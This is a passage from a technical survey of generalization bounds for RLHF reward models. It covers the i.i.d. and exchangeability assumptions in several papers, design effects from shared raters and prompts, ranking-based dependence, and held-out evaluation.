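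$$=\;\mathbb E\sup_r\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\big[\ell_r(Z_i')-\ell_r(Z_i)\big]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E\sup_r\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,\ell_r(Z_i).$$

The first inequality replaces the population risk with the average loss on the ghost sample. It holds if the expected loss on the ghost sample, given the real data, is $R(r)$, which requires the records to have the target distribution.

The equality is the symmetrization step. A sign of $-1$ swaps record $i$ with its ghost. The two have the same distribution, and the pairs are independent, so no combination of swaps changes the joint distribution. This step requires independence between records, but record 1 and record 2 can have different distributions.

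The last expression measures how well the class can fit random signs. For the linear rewards of the previous section, it is at most $2G/\sqrt n$, because the loss changes by no more than the reward gap does. The number of features does not appear in this bound. With $G=2$ and 10,000 comparisons, the fitted model's expected excess risk is at most 0.04 if the true reward is in the class.

### Independent records from different distributions

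If record $i$ has its own distribution $P_i$, one can draw its ghost from $P_i$ too, and the proof still works. The bound then applies to the average

$$\bar R(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P_i}\big[\ell_r(Z)\big].$$

Identical distribution is what allows us to call this average the risk on the next record.

A reward model might be trained on 5,000 comparisons from March, in which 80% of labels favour the shorter answer, and 5,000 from October, in which 40% do. If the model sees only length, it will predict that raters prefer the shorter answer. It will be right for 60% of new labels if half of them come from each month's distribution, which is the case the bound covers. If October's preferences persist into November, it will be right for only 40% of November's labels. More labels from March and October would only make the 60% estimate more precise. In general, the risk under another distribution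 can exceed $\bar R$ by up to $G$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. This term does not depend on $n$.

### What exchangeability provides

With exchangeable records, the symmetrization step still holds, but the first inequality can fail. Suppose there are $2n$ exchangeable records and the second half serves as the ghost sample. Swapping record $i$ with record $n+i$ leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the expected largest difference between the average losses on the two halves still satisfies the $2G/\sqrt n$ bound. But the records in the second half share whatever those in the first half have in common, so their average loss need not be near any fixed population risk.

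A developer can produce this situation without assuming anything about raters or dates by shuffling a pool of records and setting some aside at random. If the developer holds out 2,000 records from a large pool, there is a 95% probability that the accuracy on them is within 0.03 of the accuracy on all the pool's records outside the training set, even if one person wrote every label. In the earlier example of two panels and a coin, if the coin picked the first panel, a model that always predicts the shorter answer scores about 80% both in training and on held-out records, but it would score 50% across both panels.

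In *Predictive PAC learnability*, Pestov (2010) works out what can still be learned from exchangeable data. In the extreme case, every record is a copy of one random record. The learner then sees only one distinct point, so no nontrivial class is learnable in the usual sense. Pestov therefore changes the goal to a small expected error on the next record, given the records already seen. By de Finetti's theorem, the usual i.i.d. bounds then apply to the distribution drawn at the outset.

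Exchangeable records require a modestly larger sample. If $s(\delta,\varepsilon)$ i.i.d. records suffice for error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, then $s(\delta\varepsilon,\varepsilon/2)$ exchangeable ones suffice for the new goal. For a class with VC dimension 10 (a measure of capacity), $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, Pestov's formulas give about 14,000 exchangeable records, compared with 6,200 i.i.d. ones. The theorem concerns labels without noise, but the conditioning argument also applies to noisy labels. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) extends the approach to mixtures of sequences in which records depend less on each other the further apart they are.

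### The deep-network theorem

Luo and colleagues draw each prompt from a fixed distribution $\rho_s$, then a pair of responses from a fixed distribution given the prompt, then a label whose probability depends on the reward gap, for example through the Bradley-Terry model. Responses come from a finite list, and the records don't include the rater or the date. The paper splits the excess risk into a stochastic error and an approximation error, as described in the first section, and the sampling assumptions matter for the stochastic error.

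Luo and colleagues never call their comparisons i.i.d., but the proof in their appendix uses both independence and identical distribution. For a fixed network, they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average of the log-likelihoods minus their expected values, which requires independence. They then choose a finite set of networks such that every network in the class is within $1/n$ of one of them on all inputs, and add up the probabilities over that set. Because the set does not depend on the data, they need no ghost sample. Between these two steps, they replace the average of the $n$ expected values with the population log-likelihood without saying so, which requires identical distribution. Without that assumption, the same calculation would bound the error for the average of the distributions from which the comparisons were drawn.

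*VRM* (2026), by contrast, assumes outright that the records are i.i.d. draws from one unknown distribution. Its PAC-Bayes bound replaces the finite set of networks with a penalty for how far a distribution fitted to the data departs from a prior distribution.

The stochastic error in Luo and colleagues' theorem grows roughly as $\sqrt{Dp/n}$, where $D$ is the depth of the network and $p$ its number of weights. Letting depth grow as $n^{d/(2d+4\beta)}$, up to a logarithm, balances this error against the approximation error and gives the rate $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ from the first section. The constants make the prescribed network impractically large. For 20 inputs, smoothness 2 and a million comparisons, it has about 717,000 layers, each 8.2 million units wide, while the networks in their experiments have at most 13 layers and 4,096 units per layer. The bound is vacuous at the prescribed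 size, so the theorem is informative about the rate but not about any particular dataset.

To get from a small excess risk to a small error in the reward, the proof also assumes that the graph of compared responses is well connected. At every prompt, it weights each pair of responses by that pair's share of all comparisons. This is correct only if the choice of pair does not depend on the prompt, but the sampling model allows it to. Suppose raters compare responses 1 and 2 only on programming prompts, and responses 2 and 3 only on medical ones. The overall graph is connected, but no label provides information about response 3 on programming prompts.

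The last step concerns regret, the average reward that a greedy policy loses. Luo and colleagues assume a margin condition: the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given alternative with probability at most $1/2+t$ is no more than a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer close calls. The regret is then at most a constant times the squared reward error to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$, so its leading term falls as

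$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}}.$$

For 20 inputs and smoothness 2, halving this term takes about 4,096 times as much data when $\alpha$ is close to 1, and 69 billion times as much without the margin condition. The second figure is larger than necessary. A greedy choice loses at most the sum of the errors on the two responses involved, so the regret is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the squared error. This bound has an exponent of $1/2$ without any margin condition, which reduces the figure to 17 million. The paper's exponent is better only when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/2$.

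Both the regret and the margin condition are defined over $\rho_s$, the distribution of the training prompts. This theorem therefore doesn't allow users' prompts to come from a different distribution, unlike Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues, whose bound depends on how well the training data cover those prompts. The experiments don't test the premise either, since they draw every prompt independently and uniformly.

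### Raters as the source of noise

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) includes raters in the sampling model. Each rater adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the response with the larger total. A given rater's choice on a given pair is therefore deterministic, and the randomness comes from the developer drawing a rater at random. If the difference between the two biases has the standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

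This derivation makes the independence assumption hard to satisfy. Asking the same rater about the same pair twice yields the same label and no new information. Two comparisons that share a rater and a response also share a bias, and a steady taste for short answers would link a rater's labels even across unrelated prompts. Sun and colleagues note that the assumption is consistent across several responses if the biases are independent with a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values. Then, if three responses are equally good, a rater prefers the first to both of the others with probability 1/3, whereas independent labels would give 1/4.

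Sun and colleagues use an inequality from Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* (2021) for their convergence theorem. That paper assumes $n$ i.i.d. records and defines the risk on a new record drawn independently from the same distribution. The reward-model theorem inherits both assumptions. It bounds a version of the excess risk that caps the loss from any one overconfident prediction, because without a cap the expected loss of a maximum-likelihood fit can be infinite.

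The rate depends on how many comparisons are nearly unanimous. If the probability of sampling a pair on which one response wins with probability at most $t$ is no more than a constant times $t^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the risk falls roughly as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)\beta}{(1+a)\beta+d}}.$$

Bounded rewards ensure $a=1$. With 20 inputs and smoothness 2, halving the leading term then requires 64 times as much data, while halving the excess risk in Luo and colleagues' theorem requires 4,096 times as much. The borrowed inequality is sharper because its penalty for the size of the class falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

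Luo and colleagues favour clear preferences, while Sun and colleagues recommend pairs that are fairly close in reward, because they consider different errors. A clear winner makes it easy to choose the best response, but near-unanimous labels make it hard to estimate the size of the reward gap. In both papers, the condition describes the sampled pairs and may fail for the pairs that matter after training.

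### Two analyses without rater noise

Generalization can also be proved by showing that the fitted model barely changes when one training example changes. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use this approach for the policy. Their data consist only of prompts, and they take the true rewards as given, so the analysis includes no raters or comparisons.

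Write $f_S(x)$ for the objective on prompt $x$ (expected reward minus the KL penalty) of the policy trained on the prompt set $S$. Uniform stability is the largest possible change in $f_S(x)$ when one prompt in $S$ changes. It is a maximum over datasets and involves no probability. Sampling enters when one swaps a training prompt $x_i$ with a fresh prompt $x'$:

$$\mathbb E\big[f_S(x_i)\big]=\mathbb E\big[f_{S^{(i)}}(x')\big],$$

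where $S^{(i)}$ is the training set with $x'$ in place of $x_i$. The policies trained on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ differ little on $x'$, so training and expected performance are close on average. The swap requires only that the fresh prompt be exchangeable with the training prompts. The high-probability version, which Li and colleagues use, also needs independence.

The paper's bound on the policy's shortfall is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of features. It assumes that the part of any response's features outside the directions covered in training shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The paper states this coverage assumption for any training set, which literally includes $n$ copies of one prompt. In that case, the uncovered part does not shrink unless that prompt alone covers everything. The assumption is more plausible for a typical, varied dataset,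 but it then already includes much of what diverse sampling would have to provide.

The result has limited relevance to reward models. With exact rewards, the true weights are a stationary point of the training objective for every set of prompts, so an unusual mix of prompts can leave directions uncovered but cannot pull the fit towards wrong weights the way labels from biased raters can. The guarantee for stochastic gradient training also needs about $n^4$ steps to reach the same order, or $10^{16}$ for 10,000 prompts.

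Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a developer fits the policy directly to comparisons. A scaled logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities serves as an implicit reward. The error is the share of new comparisons that this reward orders incorrectly.

The prompts form $K$ pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, such as a persona's risk aversion. Each cluster supplies $Q$ i.i.d. prompts. The records in the full dataset are independent but not identically distributed, because the developer fixes in advance how many come from each cluster. The guarantee still makes sense because the target distribution gives every cluster equal weight, so it equals the average of the sampled distributions. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected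 responses, so raters never disagree.

The simplified error bound is $2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$. Even for $K=1$, it falls below 1 only when $Q$ exceeds about 5.6 billion. The theorem also requires the standard deviation within a cluster to be at most $1/(4\sqrt Q)$. This limit shrinks as data accumulate, so any fixed population with some spread eventually exceeds it, and the theorem does not establish convergence on a fixed distribution. It is more useful as an account of how training examples influence one another through shared responses and similar features. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Im and Li found that the gap in implicit reward on new statements grew more slowly when they trained on more personas at once. They add that the guarantees apply within the training distribution.

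### What a random held-out split can reveal

Developers commonly test a reward model on a randomly held-out portion of their comparisons. This detects memorization well, because a model that has memorized its training labels does worse on the held-out ones. The test needs no theorem about networks and gives a much tighter figure than the bounds above. But a random split puts the same raters, prompts, response sources and months in both sets, so the test doesn't measure how the model does when these change.

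Testing on held-out records from the same raters can hide a large error. Suppose that half of the raters favour the shorter answer with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that each rater writes prompts in a recognizable style. A flexible model can infer the rater from the prompt and score 80% on held-out records. It scores 50% on new raters whose style is unrelated to their preference.

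Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four models on comparisons from UltraFeedback. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had fairly large reward gaps but did worse than the one trained on SHP, and their training data were less well connected to the test comparisons. A random split of HH-RLHF could not have exposed this weakness because it contains no UltraFeedback comparisons.

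A data split made before policy training cannot include the responses the trained policy will produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that the optimized policy can change the distribution of future comparisons.

Holding out whole raters, whole prompts or the latest month better tests how a reward model performs on new raters, new prompts or later data. The precision of the estimate then depends on the number of held-out units, so five raters count as five draws from the population of raters, even if they wrote 5,000 labels. Holding out one month tests a single change over time, and the next change may be different.

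| Source of variation | What each theorem assumes | Step that uses it | What a random split can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Luo and colleagues: one rule for all labels. Sun and colleagues: fresh, independent biases for every comparison. Li and colleagues: known rewards. Im and Li: no disagreement within a cluster. | Hoeffding's inequality or the borrowed risk inequality, in the two theorems with noisy labels | Errors on further labels from the same raters | Errors on new raters |
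| Prompts | Luo and colleagues and Sun and colleagues: one distribution for data and target. Li and colleagues: the same, plus coverage of features. Im and Li: equal numbers from every cluster. | Equating average expected loss with population risk; for stability, swapping a training prompt with a fresh one | Overfitting to training prompts, if no prompt is on both sides | Errors on kinds of prompt missing from the pool |
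| Responses | Luo and colleagues: a finite list, with pairs chosen alike at every prompt. Sun and colleagues: samples from the model to be trained. Li and colleagues: features covered in training. Im and Li: one fixed pair per cluster. | Turning excess risk into reward error; bounding the change when one prompt changes | Errors on new pairs from the same sources | Errors on responses from the policy trained on the scores |
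| Dates | All four: no dates, and the same distribution during and after collection | Treating the average over past records as the risk on future ones | Average error over the collection period | Errors after preferences, prompts or models change |

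## Comparisons that share a prompt, a response or a rater

Preference data are cheaper to collect when each rater gives many labels and each prompt yields several comparisons, so most records share a rater, a prompt or a response with other records. How much this reduces precision depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The loss is negligible for some quantities, but for others 50,000 labels provide less information than 2,000 independent ones.

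### How the records overlap

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (*ResponseRank*, 2025) train reward models on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. Each comparison has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The 227 raters gave about 42,000 labels, an average of 184 per rater and eight per prompt.

Older datasets were more concentrated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors produced its training data, which included 33,000 prompts for the reward model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, and each response appeared in $K-1$ of them.

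In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had raters converse with a model and choose between two responses at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so later prompts contain the responses chosen in earlier comparisons, a dependence between queries and labels that a later section covers. When the researchers reviewed their crowdworkers, they found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

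### What 50,000 labels from 40 raters are worth

Suppose that $J$ raters give $m$ labels each, so that $n=Jm$. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one label, and let $\rho$ now stand for the correlation between two labels from the same rater. Labels from different raters are independent. Each label then covaries with $m-1$ others, and the average of all labels has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

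Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give the same precision. With 50,000 labels from 40 raters, $m$ is 1,250. If $\rho=0.02$, the design effect is 25.98 and the effective sample size is about 1,925.

Small differences between raters are enough to produce a correlation of 0.02. If raters choose the shorter answer half the time on average, and this share varies between raters with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the correlation is $0.07^2/0.25\approx0.02$. Most raters would then choose the shorter answer between 43% and 57% of the time.

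Collecting more labels from the same raters hardly helps. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $J/\rho$, which is 2,000 here, and a million labels from these 40 raters would give only as much information as 1,996 independent ones. The average converges to the preferences of those 40 people rather than those of the population they came from. Recruiting more raters reduces the error at a rate of $1/\sqrt J$.

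The formula assumes that every rater gives the same number of labels. If rater $j$ gives $m_j$ labels, $m$ becomes $\sum_j m_j^2/n$, which depends mostly on the most active raters. Suppose 20 raters give 2,000 labels each and another 200 give 50 each, so that the 20 supply 80% of the data, as at Anthropic. These 50,000 labels are about as informative as 1,500 independent ones. If the 220 raters had each given the same number, the labels would be about as informative as 9,000 independent ones.

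### Which estimates lose precision

The design effect accounts for a taste that affects all of a rater's labels, so it doesn't apply to contrasts within a rater, where that taste cancels. In the table below, 40 raters again give 50,000 labels with a correlation of 0.02, half of them on programming prompts and half on medical ones.

| Quantity | Standard error with independent labels (percentage points) | Standard error with rater correlation |
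|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for the shorter answer | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| Difference in that share between programming and medical prompts, if every rater labels both equally | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| The same difference, if 20 raters label only programming and 20 only medical prompts | 0.45 | 2.28 |

The second row assumes that a rater's preference for short answers is equally strong on both kinds of prompt. If its strength differs between the two kinds, the variation in that difference from rater to rater remains, and only more raters can average it out.

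For a reward model, the relevant correlation is between the products $\psi_iV_i$ of feature difference and noise within a rater, rather than between the labels. The gradient in the maximum-likelihood proof sums these products, so its variance grows when they are correlated. Some raters may favour whichever response comes first. If the software randomizes the order, this habit correlates their labels but barely affects the weight on length, because the shorter answer comes first only half the time. With random order, a preference for short answers produces no correlation in labels coded as "first response preferred", but it inflates the variance of the length weight by the full design effect. A developer who computes a single correlation from the raw labels can therefore miss this increase in variance.

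### Raters and prompts together

In MultiPref, raters and prompts cross: each rater labels many prompts, and several raters label each prompt. If few labels share both, the design effect is approximately

$$1+(m_r-1)\rho_r+(m_p-1)\rho_p,$$

with $m_r$ labels per rater and $m_p$ per prompt, and with $\rho_r$ and $\rho_p$ as the corresponding correlations. For illustration, take $\rho_r=0.02$ and $\rho_p=0.1$. MultiPref's average counts then give a design effect of 5.4, and its 42,000 labels are worth about 7,800.

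If the reward function is correctly specified, a shared prompt alone does not correlate the noise, as the discussion of Lemma 3.1 showed. The noise becomes correlated when the features omit something that all raters notice, such as a factual error in one response. Every comparison with that response then deviates from its predicted probability in the same direction. More labels on the same pair average out the raters' individual noise but not this shared deviation, so four labels on one pair provide less information about the weights than one label on each of four pairs.

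Repeated labels show how far raters agree. Kaufmann and colleagues used four labels per comparison to train a model to give larger reward gaps where raters agreed more. The model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a Bradley-Terry fit on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The test somewhat favoured their method, because the Bradley-Terry fit used only one of the four labels.

A developer does not need to know the correlations to get valid standard errors. Let $g_j$ be the sum of $\psi_iV_i$ over all labels from rater $j$, with the fitted weights in place of the true ones, and let $H$ be the total curvature of the loss. The cluster-robust estimate of the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is

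$$H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}g_jg_j^\top\Big)H^{-1}.$$

Squaring each rater's sum includes the products between that rater's labels. For crossed data, one computes the middle matrix by rater and again by prompt, adds the two, and subtracts the matrix computed by combination of rater and prompt, because the addition counts those terms twice.

The method needs many raters. The vectors $g_j$ add up to zero at an unconstrained maximum, so with 40 raters the middle matrix for raters has rank at most 39. For a reward model with 4,096 weights, the formula would assign zero variance to at least 4,057 directions. The method is usable for held-out accuracy or a few reward gaps chosen in advance, but not for the whole weight vector.

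Alternatively, the developer can resample by group, which means drawing raters with replacement, keeping all the labels of each rater drawn, refitting the model and repeating. For crossed data, the developer draws raters and prompts separately and weights each label by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. Repeated random splits do not replace this procedure. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on 30 random splits and report 95% intervals of about half a percentage point on either side. Every split reuses the same 227 raters, so these intervals leave out the uncertainty due to which raters were recruited.

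### Rankings split into pairs

Rankings are a case where the dependence is known exactly. In the standard model, Plackett-Luce, a rater picks a favourite from the list with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks a favourite from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The probability that response A ranks above response B is then the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever else is on the list.

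Each pair's noise therefore has mean zero, as the maximum-likelihood proof requires. But the pairs are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Since the first two labels determine the third, correct centring in the strict sense fails here too, but this only makes the estimate less precise.

Theorem 4.2 of Zhu and colleagues proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to the split pairs still converges. The bound has the same form as the one in Lemma 3.1, but $n$ is the number of rankings, not pairs. The proof groups the noise terms by ranking and uses independence only between groups.

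The printed proof contains a small error. It replaces the matrix $M$ with a multiple of the identity and then bounds $\|V\|^2$ by a quantity that does not grow with $n$. But $V$ has $nK(K-1)/2$ entries, each about 1/2 in size when the responses are close in reward, so $\|V\|^2$ grows in proportion to $n$. Keeping $M$, as in the proof of Lemma 3.1, fixes the argument, and the factors of $K$ cancel as the theorem states.

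Because $K$ drops out, the bound gives a ranking of nine responses no more credit than a single comparison. The large-sample result in Theorem 4.3 is sharper:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;H_1^{-1}\,\mathbb E[GG^\top]\,H_1^{-1}\big).$$

Here $G$ is the gradient from all pairs in one ranking and $H_1$ is the expected curvature from one ranking. If the pairs were independent, the middle matrix would equal $H_1$ and the variance would reduce to $H_1^{-1}$. The sandwich form is the cluster-robust formula with each ranking as a cluster.

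For responses of equal reward, the middle matrix is exactly $(K+1)/3$ times $H_1$, so the design effect is $(K+1)/3$. The 6 pairs from a ranking of four carry as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much as 10.8. The number of pairs grows with the square of $K$, but the information they carry grows only roughly in proportion to $K$. Zhu and colleagues show that maximizing the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the full ranking is more efficient in large samples than splitting it into pairs. The gain is modest when rewards are equal, since splitting loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine.

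The overlap also made OpenAI's reward model overfit within a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response could be used in $K-1$ separate updates, so one pass over the pairs amounted to several passes over the responses. The researchers therefore put all pairs from a prompt into the same batch element. This improved accuracy and log loss on validation data, and it saved computation because the model processed each response only once.

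Their loss also divides by the number of pairs in the ranking. Without this division, a ranking of nine responses would carry six times the weight of a ranking of four. These changes reduce memorization, but the data still contain the same number of independent rankings. Theorem 4.2 also requires the rankings themselves to be independent, and rankings by the same rater may not be. If 40 contractors rank 33,000 lists, each produces an average of 825 rankings.

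### Bounds from a dependency graph

A generalization bound can use the pattern of which records may depend on which, even when the strength of the dependence is unknown. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys bounds of this kind. A dependency graph represents this pattern by making each record a point, and two groups of records with no line between them must be independent.

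Suppose one colours the records so that no line joins two of the same colour. The records of each colour are then independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and one can combine the results across colours. If each record's loss varies over an interval of length $c$, Janson's inequality (2004) says that the average loss exceeds its expected value by $t$ with probability at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{\chi\,c^2}\Big),$$

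where $\chi$ is the number of colours needed. (A fractional version of $\chi$ can be slightly smaller.) In effect, $n$ records count as $n/\chi$ independent ones. The number of colours is at most $\Delta+1$, where the maximum degree $\Delta$ is the largest number of lines that meet at one record.

This approach is safe but often very pessimistic. All labels from one rater need different colours, so 50,000 labels from 40 raters count as only 40 independent labels, compared with 1,925 using the design effect with a correlation of 0.02. The graph shows which labels may depend on each other but not how strongly, so the bound must allow for the possibility that each rater repeated one verdict 1,250 times.

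When records overlap through shared items, *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013) gives a tighter bound on the number of colours needed, which is one more than the number of records containing the most frequent item. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in 8 pairs, so 9 colours suffice. The maximum-degree rule would allow 15, because each pair shares a response with 14 others. The table compares the methods for one ranking. Its first two rows assume equal rewards, and the next two rely on pairs without a common response being independent under the Plackett-Luce model.

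| Method | Worth of a ranking of 4 (6 pairs) | Worth of a ranking of 9 (36 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the full ranking | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Bradley-Terry fit to the pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Graph bound, exact number of colours | 2 | 4 |
| Graph bound, maximum degree plus one | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Theorem 4.2 of Zhu and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

### SeqRank and labels inferred by transitivity

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies a graph bound to reward learning for robots. Its method, SeqRank, compares short stretches of a robot's behaviour, called trajectories, and infers more labels by transitivity. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the software adds a label for A over C. The sequential version compares each new trajectory with the previous one, while the root version compares it with the winner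 of the comparisons so far. With a noiseless rater, $N$ answers yield on average about $1.39N$ labels in the sequential version and almost $2N$ in the root version.

Theorem 3 of the paper bounds the cost of the added dependence. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ satisfies

$$R(\theta)\;\le\;\hat R(\theta)+C_{M,\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\Delta+1}{S}},$$

where $S$ is the total number of labels, observed and inferred, and $C_{M,\delta}$ depends on $\delta$ and on the number $M$ of trajectories per round. Inference makes $S$ larger but can also raise $\Delta$. For the root version, Hwang and colleagues bound the maximum degree by less than $2M$. For the sequential version, their bound is $2+\ln(1+M/\ln(1/(1-\delta)))$.

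Corollary 3.1 sets $\delta=1/T$ after $T$ rounds, with $M$ fixed. The difference between true and empirical risk then shrinks as $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ for ordinary pairwise comparison and the root version, and as $\sqrt{(\ln T)^2/T}$ for the sequential version. The extra logarithm in the sequential rate is an artefact of the bound on the degree, which grows like $\ln T$. $M$ trajectories form at most $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so the true degree stays below that number in every round. With $M$ fixed, all three methods therefore have the rate $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$.

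The theorem also assumes that the rounds are independent, although the robot's policy in each round comes from a reward model fitted to earlier answers.

In simulation, the root version did clearly better. Across five locomotion tasks, total reward was 29% higher with the root version than with pairwise comparison for the same number of answers, and 10% higher with the sequential version. One task, a walking four-legged robot, accounts for 63% of the root version's gain, and its results varied widely between runs (354 ± 184 with pairwise comparison and 729 ± 274 with the root version). On six manipulation tasks, the average success rate was 66% with pairwise comparison, 67% with the sequential version and 82% with the root version.

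In all these simulations, the software marked the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred. The paper's assumptions of completeness (one of any two trajectories is preferred) and transitivity therefore hold except when rewards are exactly tied. Human raters don't reliably satisfy either assumption. In MultiPref, 26% of the labels are ties, which completeness rules out. Two InstructGPT contractors agreed on only 73% of comparisons, so a chain of answers from different people can easily violate transitivity.

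Noise harms the two versions differently. Suppose that answers are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the sequential version, the software infers a label for A and C only if the two answers point the same way, and the odds that it favours A are

$$\frac{P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)}{P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)}=e^{r(A)-r(B)}\,e^{r(B)-r(C)}=e^{r(A)-r(C)}.$$

These odds are correct, so inferring labels by transitivity introduces no bias here. But it also adds no information, because each inferred label is a function of answers already in the data. In large samples, a maximum-likelihood fit to the original answers is at least as precise as a fit that includes the inferred labels.

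The root version introduces bias. A newcomer that beats the champion gets an inferred win over every trajectory below the champion, while a newcomer that loses gets no inferred labels. For example, a round might contain 50 trajectories in random order, of which 49 are equally good and one beats any of the others 75% of the time. The inferred labels that involve the better trajectory would favour it only 62% of the time, and a fit to these labels alone would converge to a reward gap of 0.49 instead of the true 1.10. As the number of trajectories per round increases, the share of these labels that favour the better trajectory falls towards 60%. Repeating such rounds reduces the variance of the estimated gap but doesn't remove the bias.

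Noise also increases the number of inferred labels. If all 50 trajectories are equally good and every answer is a coin flip, 49 answers produce 637 labels on average, compared with 91 from a noiseless rater. Theorem 3 does not account for this failure because it assumes every inferred label is correct.

Hwang and colleagues tested human raters on a simulated running robot. Five participants trained it from scratch, and the root version gained 48% over pairwise comparison. The test is small, but it suggests the bias can be tolerable when most comparisons have a clear winner.

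### Shared text between responses

Overlap in the design can also be useful. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study the "topology" of a preference dataset. In a chain dataset, the language model generates every response independently. In a tree dataset, responses to a prompt branch from common beginnings, so two of them may share the same first half.

The theory models how a reward model infers the reward gap between two responses that no rater has compared. The reward model connects them by a path through other responses, where each step is either a human comparison or a similarity that the network learned in pretraining. Each step adds variance, and the expected variance over all pairs measures the reward model's uncertainty.

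Whether the tree or the chain gives less uncertainty depends on the diversity of the task and the variance of the similarity steps. Let $|D|$ be the number of comparisons, and suppose that the variance inside a cluster of similar responses falls as the number of clusters to the power $-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues treat this as the case of highly diverse tasks. If the similarity steps have large variance, the tree's uncertainty is smaller by a factor of $(\log|D|)^{1-\alpha}/\log\log|D|$. If their variance is close to zero, the chain's uncertainty is smaller by a factor of $(\log|D|)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. For 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha=0.5$, these factors are about 1.4 and 2.5, ignoring constants. For less diverse tasks, the two topologies have the same rate.

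In experiments on dialogue, summarization and school mathematics, with about 20,000 comparisons per task, language models trained with tree-based reward models won 65% of matches on average against those trained with chain-based ones. GPT-4 was the only rater for the preference labels and also judged the matches, so a bias in its labels would raise the measured win rate instead of appearing as an error. GPT-4 also saw the shared beginning of two tree responses as context, so the conditions differed in the labelling task as well as the topology. The theory covers one fixed prompt and has no rater effects, so it does not show how to divide a budget between raters, prompts and responses.

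### Holding out whole raters and whole prompts

A random split between training and test data hides most of this dependence. Kaufmann and colleagues randomly set aside 2,000 of 9,846 MultiPref comparisons for testing. MultiPref has about two comparisons per prompt, so roughly 80% of the test comparisons share their prompt with a training comparison. Nearly all the raters also appear in both sets.

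OpenAI's researchers split their prompts by the user who had submitted them, so no user in the validation or test set had prompts in the training set. In a separate experiment, they divided the contractors who rated responses into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of labels correctly for contractors in the training groups and 69.6% for the others. The 2.8-point drop estimates how much accuracy falls only for new raters who are similar to the original ones. All the contractors had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

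With crossed data, one can measure both effects in a single design. A developer who holds out 20% of raters and 20% of prompts gets four sets of labels:

| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Training raters** | 64% of labels, for training and a small random test set | 16%, tests new prompts |
| **Held-out raters** | 16%, tests new raters | 4%, tests both |

In MultiPref, the smallest set would contain about 1,700 labels from 45 raters. If the correlation within a rater is 0.02, an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop but too large to detect a 2.8-point drop with confidence. If accuracy falls mainly for held-out raters, the developer should recruit more raters before buying more labels from the current raters. If it falls mainly for held-out prompts, the developer should collect each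 new label on a new prompt.

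## Raters who disagree and the reward the estimate converges to

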